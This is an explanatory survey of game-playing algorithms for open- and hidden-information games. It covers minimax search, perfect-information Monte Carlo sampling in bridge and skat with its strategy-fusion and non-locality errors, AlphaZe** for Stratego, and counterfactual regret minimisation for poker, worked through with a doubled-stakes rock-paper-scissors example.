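# AlphaGo-Style Search and Regret-Based Equilibrium Solving in Games of Open and Hidden Information

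## Open and hidden information, equilibrium and exploitability

The game-playing programs that overtook the best human players came out of two fairly separate lines of work. Programs for Go and chess look ahead from the current position by trying out moves and replies to some depth, then score the positions they reach with an evaluator, which is a neural network in DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Programs for poker compute a strategy for the whole game, or a large part of it, by playing against themselves many times. They give more weight to actions that would have won more than they actually won (the difference is called "regret"), until no opponent could gain much against the resulting strategy.

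For any AlphaGo-style search or regret-based method, we can ask what it assumes about the opponent and about what each player knows, and what it guarantees. Answering these questions takes a few terms from game theory, most of which matter because poker players, unlike Go players, have private information.

### Histories, information sets and strategies

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board that both can see. This makes Go a game of perfect information, or open information, like chess. Backgammon is also an open game, even though it involves luck, because both players see each dice roll.

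Poker is a game of imperfect, or hidden, information. In Texas hold'em, the variant that most of the research uses, the dealer gives each player two private cards and later turns up five shared cards. Over four rounds of betting, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. Players see all the bets and shared cards but not their opponents' private cards, which decide who wins if nobody folds.

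A history is the full sequence of moves and chance events so far, including the ones that some players did not see. A Go player always knows the history, while a poker player knows only that it is one of many. An information set is the set of all histories that one player cannot tell apart. In heads-up (two-player) hold'em, a player who has just looked at their own cards has 50 cards left unseen. The opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs, so the information set contains 1,225 histories.

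*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example with dice. Two players roll two dice each, and each player shows one die and hides the other. Player 2 knows three of the four numbers, so player 2's information set has six histories, one for each face of player 1's hidden die. An onlooker who sees only the two open dice must consider 36 histories. This larger set also matters because it contains every history consistent with what both players know in common.

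A strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each information set. Since the player cannot tell the histories in an information set apart, the rule must give the same probabilities for all of them. In poker, for example, a player cannot choose to fold when the opponent has aces and call when the opponent is bluffing.

This restriction is why good poker players randomise and Go players don't need to. In a two-player open game, every position has one value under best play, and a player who knew those values could pick the best move every time. A poker player who always bet strong cards and never bet weak ones would reveal a strong hand with every bet.

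### A worked example: the double-scissors game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If u₁ and u₂ are the players' average winnings, then u₁ + u₂ = 0 however they play. Go and chess are zero-sum, and so is heads-up poker if the house takes no cut.

A small game of this kind can illustrate the remaining ideas. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) modified rock-paper-scissors by doubling the stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. They named it Rock-Paper-Scissors+, though "the double-scissors game" is easier to remember. The table shows player 1's points, and player 2's points are the negative of these.

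| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The game is the same whether the players move at the same moment or player 1 writes a move on a slip of paper and lays it face down before player 2 chooses. In the second version, player 2 has a single information set containing three histories. If the slip were face up, player 2 would win every round.

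A best response to a strategy is any strategy that wins the most points against it. The best response to a player who always chooses rock is paper, which wins 1 point a round. Choosing each move a third of the time is optimal in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but it can be beaten in this version, where rock wins 2 points against scissors. An opponent who always chooses rock gains an average of a third of a point per round, winning 2 points from scissors and losing 1 point to paper, each a third of the time.

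To find a safe mixture, let r, p and s be its probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Against this mixture, rock earns 2s − p on average, paper earns r − 2s, and scissors earns 2p − 2r. The game treats both players alike, so a mixture is safe if no reply earns more than zero on average. That requires p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p. Together, these give p ≥ 2s ≥ r ≥ p, so p, 2s and r must be equal. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the only safe mixture is 0.4 rock, 0.4 paper and 0.2 scissors.

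| Reply | Against rock (0.4) | Against paper (0.4) | Against scissors (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| **Paper** | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When both players use this mixture, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with that property, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium. Equivalently, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

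At this equilibrium, each of the three moves is worth exactly zero, so a player could switch to rock every time and lose nothing, as long as the opponent did not react. The 40/40/20 split matters only because the opponent can react, so a program that looks one move ahead and finds three zeros cannot recover it.

### The value of a game and the exploitability of a strategy

In a two-player zero-sum game it does no harm to reveal a good strategy in advance, so long as the random choices themselves stay secret. This is the content of the minimax theorem, which Ganzfried (2026) restates in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. With σ₁ and σ₂ for the two players' strategies, there is a number v such that

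v = max over σ₁ of [min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)] = min over σ₂ of [max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)]

On the left, player 1 commits first and player 2 gives the best possible reply. On the right the order is reversed, and the result is the same. The value of the game is v to player 1 and −v to player 2. In the double-scissors game v is zero, but in other games it may not be. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and a single round of betting, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand when both players play perfectly.

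Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it for player 1 as

exploitability(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b(σ₁))

where v₁ is the value of the game to player 1 and b(σ₁) is the opponent's best response to σ₁. In words, it is the amount a strategy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows it and replies as well as possible. In the double-scissors game the equilibrium mixture has exploitability 0, equal thirds has 1/3, always rock has 1, and always scissors has 2. Only equilibrium strategies score zero.

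For a large game nobody may know v₁. The way around this is to let the players alternate seats. The values of the two seats cancel, and the average exploitability of a program that plays σ₁ in one seat and σ₂ in the other becomes

exploitability(σ) = [u₂(σ₁, b(σ₁)) + u₁(b(σ₂), σ₂)] / 2

That is simply what a perfect opponent would win per hand.

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A program that always folds gives up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so its exploitability is 750. Johanson and colleagues also measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found exploitabilities from 135 to 422. A strong professional aims to win about 50. The programs' figures are worst cases, because an opponent who could not study a program's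 complete strategy would be unlikely to win anything close to 135.

A program can compute a best response by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the responder's information sets, it weights the possible histories by how likely the fixed strategy makes them and picks the action with the highest average payoff. This is simple in concept but slow in large games. Heads-up limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and a plain pass through them at three billion states a second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues reorganised the calculation around what both players can see, which cut the time to a little over a day on 72 processors.

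Even that is infeasible in larger games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a learned opponent as an approximate best response. The learned opponent's average winnings are a lower bound on the true exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. A low score could therefore mean that the strategy is strong or that the learned opponent is weak.

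### What equilibrium play promises

Suppose two people play a zero-sum game, swapping seats after every hand, and one of them uses an equilibrium strategy in both seats. That player averages at least v in one seat and at least −v in the other, so at least zero overall. This holds against any opponent, whether a beginner or someone who has memorised the whole strategy. The guarantee is only on average, so the player can still lose a particular session through bad cards.

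A two-player zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but if each player picks a strategy from a different one, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. A program can therefore compute its own equilibrium strategy without considering which equilibrium the opponent is playing.

Equilibrium play does not guarantee the largest win against a weak opponent. Against someone who always chooses scissors in the double-scissors game, the equilibrium mixture wins 2 points with rock 40% of the time, loses 2 points with paper 40% of the time, and ties otherwise, for an average of zero. Always choosing rock would win 2 points every round. An equilibrium strategy gains only from mistakes that lose value against it. Many poker mistakes do, such as folding a pair of aces before the first bet, because they lose money against any sensible strategy.

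PULPO, one of the seven programs that Johanson and colleagues measured, had an exploitability of 399, nearly three times that of the least exploitable entrant. It still won the 2010 bankroll event, in which programs compete to win the most money from the whole field, because its designers had accepted higher exploitability in order to win more from weak programs.

The trade is risky because a player who leaves equilibrium to punish a mistake can be punished too. A player who switches to rock against an opponent who favors scissors loses a point a round once the opponent switches to paper. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that limits this risk. The program gathers statistics on how the opponent departs from equilibrium, then computes a counter-strategy against an opponent who follows the observed pattern part of the time and plays freely the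 rest. Before using the counter-strategy, the program measures its exploitability by computing the exact best response to it, and discards the counter-strategy if the exploitability exceeds a fixed limit.

In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, one such compromise captured 46% of the possible extra winnings against a flawed opponent and was only 6% as exploitable as the all-out counter-strategy. That seems to me a very good trade-off, but it depends on computing exact best responses between hands, which isn't feasible in the poker that people play.

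*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) drops the safety check and trains a poker program against a varied pool of weak opponents. The program learned to win more from weak play, including kinds absent from its training, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. The last result is weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit, because an equilibrium opponent does not adjust its play to exploit weaknesses. In the double-scissors game, for example, it wins nothing on average even from a player who always chooses rock.

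### Three or more players

The safety guarantee does not hold with three players. In a two-player zero-sum game, any money your opponent loses goes to you. With three players, a move that makes one opponent lose money can benefit the other opponent instead, and you may lose money too. In three-player Kuhn poker, some equilibria let the second player shift winnings from one rival to the other without losing anything, so a rival can lose money without making a mistake.

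The players also can no longer choose their equilibria independently. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing around the ring is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their own place in it, they will almost certainly not be evenly spaced.

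Finding an equilibrium is also much harder with three or more players. Two-player zero-sum games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for games with more players. Ganzfried reports that the fastest exact solver took 1.1 seconds on three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, but failed to finish in eight hours with five. His approximate method reached an exploitability of 0.0016 in the five-card game. With more than two players, this means that no player could gain more than 0.0016 by changing strategy alone, but it doesn't limit how much a player could lose if others change theirs.

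Brown and Sandholm concluded that the right theoretical goal in such games was unclear. For six-player poker, they adopted the practical goal of building a program that consistently beats elite human professionals.

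## Before 2007: looking ahead with evaluations, and why it fails when information is hidden

In a two-player open game, a program can find perfect play by starting from the end. The rules fix the result of every finished position. One move earlier, the player to move will pick the best finished position within reach, so the earlier position is worth exactly as much as that one. Repeating this step back to the opening gives every position a value. The procedure is known as backward induction, or minimax, because one player tries to maximise the score and the other to minimise it. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, a paper about a bridge program of that name, sets out the rule in three cases:

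value(p) = the result, if the game is over at position p

value(p) = the largest value among the positions one move on, if player 1 is to move

value(p) = the smallest value among the positions one move on, if player 2 is to move

Suppose player 1 can move to A or B. From A, player 2 can end the game with a score of 3 or −2 for player 1, and from B with a score of 1 or 0. Then A is worth −2 and B is worth 0, so player 1 should choose B, even though A can lead to the highest score.

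### Stopping early

Chess has far too many positions for a program to work backwards from the end of the game. In the late 1940s Claude Shannon and Alan Turing each worked out a way to look a few moves ahead instead and score the positions reached with a formula. Shannon's formula counted a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as three, with small adjustments for mobility and weak pawns. Such a formula is called an evaluation function, and the positions where the search stops are the leaves of the search. Depth-limited minimax treats the leaf scores as final results and works backwards from them.

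Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip much of the tree. In the example above, suppose the program has already found that B is worth 0. As soon as it finds the reply to A that scores −2, it can drop A without looking at any other replies. Ginsberg notes that in a game with b legal moves per position, pruning cuts the effective number to about b^0.75 if the program tries moves in random order and to √b if it always tries the best move first. In chess, which typically has 35 moves per position, that means about 14 or 6.

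Later programs searched deeper and evaluated positions better. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself, and averaged over the possible dice rolls when it looked ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second.

Stopping early is sound in these games because each position has one value. A newspaper reader can solve a chess problem without knowing how the pieces got there or how often such a position comes up. (Ginsberg points out that chess has a hidden count of repeated positions, which must be treated as part of the position.) Depth-limited minimax therefore picks a perfect move if the leaf scores are the true values. It assumes that the opponent will reply perfectly, and a weaker reply can only help. Real chess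 programs only estimate the leaf scores, so they lose this guarantee. Searching deeper usually makes up for the errors, but in the 1980s researchers constructed artificial games in which it made decisions worse.

### Dealing the hidden cards at random

A card player does not know which position to search from. In 1989 David Levy suggested a way to handle this in bridge, a game between two partnerships in which each player holds 13 cards. In each round, called a trick, every player puts down one card and the best card wins. Before play starts, the sides bid for a contract, a promise to win a certain number of tricks. One player, the declarer, then tries to win that many, with their partner's cards face up on the table.

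Levy proposed dealing the unseen cards at random, working out the result of each possible move as if everyone could see all the cards, and repeating this for many deals. The program then plays the move m with the highest average score s(m, d) over the sampled deals d. This method is called perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling (PIMC).

Ginsberg's program GIB, released in 1998, was the first strong program to use it. GIB typically sampled 50 deals per decision, all consistent with the bidding, and gave less weight to deals in which an opponent would probably have played a different card earlier. Its solver could work out a full 52-card deal in about a second because it stored results for sets of similar positions instead of single positions.

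GIB solved 100 of 180 problems from a commercial teaching program, while Bridge Baron, an established rival, solved 33. In a card-play contest against 34 of the world's best players at the 1998 world championships, GIB led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. Every other competitive bridge program soon switched to similar methods, and *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) still described sampling as the state of the art.

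### Strategy fusion

Ginsberg also gives a simple case where the method fails. A declarer has four ways to play and doesn't know which opponent holds the queen of spades. The last column shows the result the program gets from its sampled deals.

| Line of play | When it works | True chance | Estimate from sampled deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | West has the queen | 50% | 50% |
| **B** | East has the queen | 50% | 50% |
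| **C** | The declarer puts off the guess, then guesses right | 50% | 100% |
| **D** | Always | 100% | 100% |

Line C looks perfect because in every sampled deal the program can see all the cards when it has to guess. The program therefore chooses between C and D at random, although D is twice as good. Sampling more deals would not help, because C would score 100% in every one of them.

In 1998 Ian Frank and David Basin named this error strategy fusion. The search combines one strategy for the deals where West has the queen with another for the deals where East has it, but a real player can't tell these deals apart and has to use one strategy for both. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, point out that the error hurts play only if a better move exists. Without line D, the program would pick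 C, which is no worse than guessing straight away.

Strategy fusion also means that the program places no value on gaining information, since it calculates as if it will know everything by the next move. It places no value on hiding information either, since the opponents in its calculations can see its cards. Cazenave and Ventos describe a hand in which the program may throw away the king of spades because the ace would always capture it if the cards were open. A real opponent holding the ace might not play it at the right moment, and the king would then win a trick.

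### Non-locality

The other error Frank and Basin describe, non-locality, arises because the value of a situation can depend on parts of the game that the players did not reach. Long and colleagues give an example that amounts to a coin game. Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and player 2 does not. Player 1 can stop the game, winning on heads and losing on tails, or make player 2 guess the result. If player 2 guesses right, player 2 wins.

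When player 2 samples possible coins, heads and tails come up equally often, so either guess looks as good as the other. But player 1 would have stopped on heads, so the coin must be tails, and player 2 can win every time by guessing tails. Player 2's search misses this because it doesn't include the option to stop that player 1 turned down.

GIB partly addresses this problem by weighting deals according to the opponents' earlier play. To weight them correctly, though, the program would need to know the opponents' strategy, and a good opponent's strategy depends on how the program will play later.

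Non-locality can remain even after a program has removed strategy fusion for its own moves. Cazenave and Ventos show this with three equally likely deals and an opponent who knows which deal is real. The opponent can move to D or E. At E, the player can win only in deal 1. At D, the player must choose between a move that wins only in deal 1 and a move that wins in deals 2 and 3.

At D, the player does better to choose the move that wins only in deal 1, even though the other move wins in deals 2 and 3. If the player chooses the other move, the opponent goes to D in deal 1 and to E in deals 2 and 3, and wins every time. With the move that wins in deal 1, the player wins that deal wherever the opponent goes, which is a third of the time. The αμ algorithm can find this move because it keeps both options at D, each as a list of the deals it wins, and chooses only after combining them with the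 options at E.

Such repairs can make a large difference. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) compared sampling with new algorithms on a large set of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66% of the problems. The best new algorithm solved over 95% and was accurate enough to reveal five errors in the expert text that the problems came from.

### Exact values are not enough

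Strategy fusion makes the program's estimates wrong, but correcting them would not solve the problem. The double-scissors game (rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes whenever someone plays scissors) shows why.

Sampling does badly in this game from the start. Player 1 writes down a move, and the method assumes that player 2 will see it. Under that assumption, rock loses 1 point to paper, paper loses 2 to scissors, and scissors loses 2 to rock. Rock is the least bad choice, so the program plays it every time, and an opponent who notices can win a point a round with paper. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) uses a similar game to illustrate the problem.

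Brown and colleagues pointed out that even a perfect evaluator would score all three moves at their equilibrium value of zero, so a one-move search would have no basis for choosing the 40/40/20 mixture over any other. In Go, by contrast, exact leaf values would be enough for perfect play.

The zeros are correct only as long as player 2 keeps playing 40/40/20. Suppose player 1 raises rock to 46% and cuts paper to 36% and scissors to 18%. Player 2's best reply is now to play paper every time. Rock is then worth −1 instead of 0, and player 1 loses an average of 0.1 points a round. Player 2 still can't see the move written on the slip, but can respond to how often player 1 chooses each move.

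Brown and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper on combining learning and search that when information is hidden, an action's value may depend on how likely the player is to choose it. In poker, for example, a bluff makes money if it's rare enough that opponents usually fold, but loses money if they come to expect it. In chess, where nothing is hidden, a move's value doesn't depend on how often the player makes it.

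When information is hidden, a situation described only by the moves so far has no single value. Its value also depends on how likely each possible history is, which depends on the players' strategies. Later programs, beginning with those for no-limit poker, fixed depth-limited search by including these probabilities in the evaluation or by letting the opponent adapt their strategy at the leaves, where the search stops.

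### Why sampled deals often work anyway

Perfect-information sampling assumes that everyone will see all the cards after the next move, and it guarantees nothing about the resulting play. Yet it produced expert-level programs for bridge and for skat, a German 32-card game in which one player competes against two others. Long and colleagues investigated why.

They generated small artificial games, each eight moves long with two choices per move, and varied three properties. Leaf correlation is the chance that the last choice makes no difference to who wins. Bias is how strongly the outcomes favour one player. Disambiguation is how quickly play reveals the hidden information. For each setting they made 10,000 games and had the sampling method play each one once from each side against an equilibrium strategy.

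Sampling did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last choice usually decided the game. Sampling assumes the player will see all the cards by then and can always win at the end, so the earlier moves seem not to matter. It did much better when play revealed the hidden information quickly. It also lost little when play revealed very little of that information, but so did a player who moved at random, because luck decided most of those games.

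In real games of skat and hearts, the researchers measured leaf correlations from 0.8 to nearly 1, and the set of deals each player considered possible shrank quickly as cards appeared. Results from their artificial games with similar properties suggested that sampling would lose only about 0.1 points a game against equilibrium play, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

They also compared sampling with near-equilibrium play in 3,000 skat games that were still undecided with three tricks left. Sampling lost 0.42 tournament points per deal through its mistakes. Only about 15% of games are undecided at that stage, so the average loss over all games was 0.063 points. That comes to about 11 points over a 180-deal tournament, while luck alone typically moves a player's score by hundreds. This is good evidence that the errors hardly matter in the skat endgame, though it doesn't cover mistakes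 made earlier in the hand.

Kuhn poker, the three-card toy game, is a much worse fit for sampling. Its leaf correlation was 0.5, and no card is revealed until the end. Sampling still broke even with the equilibrium player because it avoided moves that are bad against every opponent. Against an opponent who knew its strategy, it lost 0.083 bets a hand going first and 0.166 going second, for an average loss, or exploitability, of about 0.125. Random play had an exploitability of about 0.46.

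This comparison shows a weakness in the rest of the study, which the researchers acknowledge. An equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt, so small losses against it do not show that sampling is hard to exploit in skat or hearts. The results do explain why sampling does well against players who don't study it, which is what most card tournaments test.

Sampling works less well in some card games than in skat. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tested a search that redealt the unseen cards before every simulated game. The search won 26% of its games against an expert program, while a version that could see the real cards won 85%. The gap overstates the effect of hidden information itself, because seeing the cards also removes strategy fusion. Researchers continue to use sampling mainly because it has few requirements. *Unsound Search with Policy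 and Value Networks* (2026), on the card game Legends of Code and Magic, notes that sampling works where sound methods can't because it doesn't have to list every possible hidden state.

### AlphaZe∗∗

A modern version of Levy's idea replaces the bridge solver with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *AlphaZe∗∗* (Blüml, Czech and Kersting, 2023) applies this approach to two board games. In Barrage Stratego, each player has eight pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones.

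On each turn, AlphaZe∗∗ samples a few possible positions and runs an AlphaZero-style search on each, guided by a neural network. Each search produces a probability for every move, and the program averages these probabilities. Levy's method would average the values instead, which gives more weight to positions where the player is already winning. Some versions were given the true position during the first part of training. This helped only slightly. The version that started this way won 55 of 100 Barrage Stratego games against one that didn't.

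The Barrage Stratego program trained for 16 days. It played four programs built on handwritten rules, all entered in a 2012 university competition, and P2SRO, which learns by repeatedly training new strategies to beat a mixture of its old ones. The table gives the share of games won. The two AlphaZe∗∗ rows differ in how many positions the program searched for each sample.

| Program | vs Asmodeus | vs Celsius | vs Celsius 1.1 | vs Vixen | vs P2SRO |
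|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaZe∗∗, 800 positions** | 58% | 38% | 34% | 46% | 4% |
| **AlphaZe∗∗, 25,000 positions** | 74% | 72% | 68% | 68% | 16% |
| **P2SRO** | 81% | 70% | 69% | 65% | – |

With the deeper search, AlphaZe∗∗ did about as well as P2SRO against the rule-based programs. The paper gives the number of starting positions as 100 in one place and 25 in another, each played twice, so gaps of two or three points could easily be luck. AlphaZe∗∗ lost to P2SRO by far too much for luck to explain. That loss fits the theory that a method with no equilibrium guarantee can beat weak opponents and still lose badly to one that plays well.

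AlphaZe∗∗ adapted better than P2SRO when the rules changed. After the researchers blocked ten squares on the board without retraining either program, AlphaZe∗∗'s share of wins against P2SRO rose to about 40%. A search can take new rules into account as it looks ahead, which a strategy learned in advance can't do.

More samples did not always help. In Stratego, three samples per turn worked better than six or twelve, and results recovered only at twenty. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to strategy fusion, in which averaging good plans for very different positions can produce a plan that suits none of them. They also found that the program sometimes switched plans between moves because it drew new samples each time.

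Li, Guei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, tried to reduce strategy fusion by searching all the sampled positions in a single tree. At each new node, their program averages the network's outputs over the samples, discarding any sample in which the moves leading there would be illegal. A second network picks the samples, choosing the 5 out of 50 candidates that best fit what the player has seen.

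The researchers trained their own version of AlphaZe∗∗ and tested it and their program against the same six opponents. In Phantom Go, which is Go with the opponent's stones hidden, AlphaZe∗∗ won 59% of games and their program won 88%. In Dark Hex, the figures were 68% and 82%. The single tree accounted for much of the gain in Phantom Go, where it won 77% even with random samples. In Dark Hex, it won only 61% with random samples, less than AlphaZe∗∗, so the gain there depended on choosing samples well. All six opponents were earlier versions of the two programs, so the results show which program is stronger but not how much a well-prepared opponent could win against either.

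## 2007 to 2015: counterfactual regret minimisation and the solving of limit poker

Sampling deals can produce a strong card player, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much a well-prepared opponent could win. Poker researchers wanted that guarantee, so they tried to compute an equilibrium directly. The oldest way is to list every deterministic strategy for each player, work out the payoff for every pair, and solve the resulting table with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The list soon gets too long to use. Even Leduc hold'em, with only six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic strategies.

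*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers reduced the memory needed to solve poker games. In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker with about four million information sets, using a linear program that grows with the size of the game instead of the number of strategies. However, the efficient solvers for such programs need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, and full-scale poker has hundreds of trillions. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which researchers at the University of Alberta published in 2007, needs memory that grows only in proportion to the number of information sets.

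### Regret and regret matching

Regret is how much more a player would have won by always choosing one particular action than by playing as it did. Suppose a player uses strategy σᵗ in round t, and action a would have earned vᵗ(a) in that round. After T rounds, the total regret for a is

Rᵀ(a) = sum over t = 1 to T of [vᵗ(a) − sum over b of σᵗ(b) × vᵗ(b)]

The second term in the brackets is what the player's actual mixture earned on average. A positive total means the player should have chosen action a more often.

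Regret matching turns these totals into the next strategy. It assigns each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total and assigns the rest zero, so totals of 3, 1 and −5 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. If no total is positive, it assigns every action the same probability.

In the double-scissors game, paper beats rock for 1 point, and any win involving scissors is worth 2. Two players who both use this rule start by playing each action a third of the time. Against that mixture, rock earns 1/3 of a point on average, paper loses 1/3 and scissors breaks even, while the mixture itself earns nothing. Rock is therefore the only action with positive regret, and both players switch to it completely. Because the game is symmetric, their strategies continue to change in the same way.

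| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Total regret afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |
| **5** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.13, 0.2, 1.87 |

The strategies never settle, because each player keeps moving towards whatever would have beaten the other's recent play. Both go from rock to paper to scissors and back, and the cycles get longer. In round 100 both play rock 47% of the time, paper 53% and scissors never. An opponent who knew this could win 0.47 points a round on average by always choosing paper.

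The average of all the strategies so far behaves much better.

| Rounds played | Average rock | Average paper | Average scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 42% | 50% | 8% | 0.25 |
| **20** | 49% | 36% | 15% | 0.19 |
| **50** | 50% | 32% | 19% | 0.12 |
| **100** | 47% | 33% | 20% | 0.08 |

The average strategy circles the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and slowly approaches it. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors would make a poor demonstration because regret matching starts at its equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. *Learning not to Regret* (2023) used a biased version in its experiments for the same reason.

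### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Suppose player 1 has won an average of w points a round, so player 2 has won −w. Let b₁ be what player 1 could have averaged with the best fixed strategy against player 2's average strategy, and define b₂ the same way for player 2. Player 1's average regret for not using that best strategy is b₁ − w, and player 2's is b₂ + w, so the two regrets add up to b₁ + b₂. Half of that sum is the exploitability of a program that alternates seats and plays each seat's average strategy.

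If both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies have an exploitability of at most ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing only their own strategy. In the double-scissors run, the largest total regret after 100 rounds is 7.8, an average of 0.08 per round, which is the same as the exploitability in the table.

Regret matching keeps regret low against any opponent, even one trying to make it fail. Total regret after T rounds is at most L√(|A|T), where |A| is the number of actions and L is the largest difference between two actions' payoffs in a single round. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In the double-scissors game L is 4, so the bound after 100 rounds is 0.69 per round. The actual average regret was about a ninth of that.

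### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching needs a regret total for every action, and if a poker game is treated as one big table, each action is a complete strategy. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that a program can instead run a separate regret matcher at each information set. They proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets, so if every local regret falls towards zero, the overall regret must fall too.

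For this to work, each information set needs the right kind of value. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = sum over histories h in I of [chance that the other player and the cards lead to h] × [average result from h after a]

The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had been trying to reach I.

In Kuhn poker, for example, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the higher card wins. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and passes, and player 2 bets one more chip. Player 1 must fold or call without knowing whether player 2 holds the jack or the king. Each of these deals has a probability of 1/6, and on the first iteration player 2 bets half the time with either card, so each history gets a weight of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12.

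Folding loses one chip whichever card the opponent holds, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a value of zero. Player 1's starting strategy mixes the two actions equally and has a value of −1/12. The regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so player 1 always calls here on the next iteration.

On that next iteration player 1 also starts betting every queen, so it never reaches this decision. CFR still updates the strategy there, because the weights don't include player 1's probability of passing. If they did, a player who stopped passing would stop learning how to play after a pass.

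One iteration of CFR goes as follows.

1. Starting from the first move, the program walks through the whole game tree, keeping track of how likely each player's current strategy and the cards make each history.
2. At the end of each possible game it reads off the payoff, then works back up the tree, computing the counterfactual value of every action at every information set.
3. It subtracts the value of the current strategy at each information set from the value of each action there, and adds the difference to that action's total regret.
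4. It uses regret matching at each information set to set the strategy for the next iteration.
5. It adds the current strategy to a running average, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that a single walk through the tree is enough for these calculations. The weighting in the last step gives an iteration little influence at a decision the player rarely reached in that iteration. If player 1 passes with a queen 10% of the time on one iteration and 90% on another, the second counts nine times as much towards the average strategy for a queen after a pass.

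Zinkevich and colleagues proved that player i's average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ × |Iᵢ| × √|A| / √T

where Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible payoffs, |Iᵢ| is the number of information sets where the player acts, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. To halve the error, a program needs four times as many iterations. A game with twice as many information sets also needs four times as many iterations for the same guarantee.

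In practice CFR does far better than the theorem's bound. In the researchers' poker experiments, the number of iterations needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets, rather than to its square as the bound allows. Their largest run had 57 million information sets and lasted 2 billion iterations. For a run of that size, the bound allows an average regret of around a thousand times the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. They also proved a tighter bound for poker. The theorem shows that CFR will eventually reach equilibrium, but finding out how close it has come requires measuring exploitability.

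### Sampling parts of the tree

A full pass over the tree is slow, so the 2007 program dealt one set of cards at random on each iteration and updated only the information sets those cards could reach. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) extended this idea to games in general. Its versions explore part of the tree and divide each payoff by the probability of having sampled it. The estimated regrets are then correct on average, though any single estimate may be far off.

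External sampling tries every action for one player but samples a single action for the opponent and for chance. Outcome sampling plays out one complete game per iteration. The researchers timed both on Goofspiel, a bidding game with 98 million histories in the version they used. A full pass took 110 seconds, an external sample 150 milliseconds and an outcome sample 150 microseconds.

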